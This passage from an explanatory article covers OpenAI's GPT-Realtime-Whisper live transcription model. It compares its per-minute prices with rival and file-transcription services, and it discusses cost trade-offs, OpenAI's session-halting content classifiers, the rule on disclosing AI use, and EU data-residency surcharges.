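Bolna, the voice-agent company whose results for Indian languages OpenAI quoted at launch, offers GPT-Realtime-Whisper as a transcription option. Customers can choose the delay level, which defaults to `medium`, and turn on noise reduction for call centres. Bolna's documentation also lists built-in voice activity detection as a feature of the model. This conflicts with OpenAI's documentation for transcription sessions, so Bolna's own software may be detecting the turns. Bolna's documentation does not show how many customers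 use the model.

### Prices

GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs $0.017 a minute, or $1.02 an hour. File transcription with GPT-Transcribe costs $0.0045 a minute, according to OpenAI's *GPT Transcribe*, or $0.27 an hour. A company with 500 hours of audio a month has 30,000 minutes to transcribe:

30,000 × $0.017 = $510

30,000 × $0.0045 = $135

The table adds other prices from OpenAI's list of early November 2026 and the rivals' streaming prices that Artificial Analysis reported in June.

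| Model | Audio | Price per 1,000 minutes | Cost of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Live | $17.00 | $510 |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | Live | $17.00 | $510 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | Live | $6.50 | $195 |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | Live | $4.00 | $120 |
| Soniox | Live | $2.00 | $60 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | Recordings | $6.00 | $180 |
| GPT-Transcribe | Recordings | $4.50 | $135 |
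| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Recordings | $3.00 | $90 |

Artificial Analysis found streaming prices between $2 and $17 per 1,000 minutes, with GPT-Realtime-Whisper at the top of that range. ElevenLabs and Cartesia charged much less and made fewer errors in the firm's June test. Soniox was the cheapest but had an error rate of 11.9%, more than twice GPT-Realtime-Whisper's.

Live transcription doesn't have to cost more than transcribing recordings. At June prices, Cartesia's live service was slightly cheaper than GPT-Transcribe is for recordings. Most of the difference between $510 and $135 comes from OpenAI's pricing, and a company willing to use another supplier could avoid it.

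For a small product, the saving may not be worth the work of switching. Moving 500 hours a month from OpenAI to ElevenLabs would save $315 a month, perhaps less than a day of a developer's time costs. At 50,000 hours a month, the saving would be $31,500, which would pay for a good deal of testing. A company may also prefer to keep one supplier for its voice agent and its transcripts, or may need to transcribe a language other than English, the only one the benchmark covers.

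Live text costs a company that stays with OpenAI an extra $0.75 per hour of audio. If an employee costs $20 an hour, live text is worth the extra cost once it saves more than 2.25 minutes of work per hour of calls. An adviser who no longer types notes during calls could easily save that much, but live text saves no time when the transcripts go into an archive that nobody opens until the following week.

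Live captions are a simpler case, because a transcript that arrives after the event can't replace them. Captioning an eight-hour conference with GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs $8.16, which is probably too little to affect whether the organisers offer captions.

Showing live text and then transcribing the recording again with GPT-Transcribe costs $0.0215 a minute, or $645 for 500 hours, about a quarter more than live text alone. The second transcript may be worth the money for a product that keeps permanent records, especially if it can supply names and technical terms as keywords.

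Giving each speaker a separate audio track can raise the bill much further. OpenAI charges by the duration of the audio. If that includes silence, transcribing six continuous tracks would cost $6.12 for each hour of meeting. An application can save money by sending each track only while that person is speaking, but it may miss quiet remarks.

A company that builds a voice agent from a chain of models pays for the language model and the speech generator as well as transcription. According to OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 a minute while active, plus the cost of the text model behind it. Running GPT-Realtime-Whisper beside it would add about a third to the per-minute charge.

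### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI runs automatic classifiers on Realtime API sessions and can halt a conversation if they detect a breach of its rules on harmful content. It announced this policy for the whole API, with no exception for transcription.

This could matter to a service that transcribes speech it doesn't control. A court hearing may include threats read out as evidence, and a caller to a crisis line may describe violence. OpenAI's launch post gives no figures for how often the classifiers stop a session by mistake. An application that needs a complete transcript should keep its own copy of the audio, detect when a session ends early, and have another transcription service ready.

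Developers must also make clear to users that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. A phone agent with a natural voice should say so at the start of the call. The rule is harder to apply to captions, because their readers aren't talking to the model. A short label such as "automatic captions" would tell them that AI produced the text and that it may contain mistakes. OpenAI's usage policies separately forbid developers from using the model's output for spam or deception.

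For applications based in the EU, OpenAI says the Realtime API fully supports data residency, an option for keeping customers' data in the region. OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing with models released on or after 5 March 2026. GPT-Realtime-Whisper came out two months later, so the surcharge probably applies, although the price list does not name it. The surcharge would raise the price to $0.0187 a minute and the bill for 500 hours from $510 to $561.

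Customers who use the model through Azure need to check Microsoft's terms instead of OpenAI's. Microsoft offers it as a "Global Standard" deployment, so OpenAI's arrangement for EU data may not apply.
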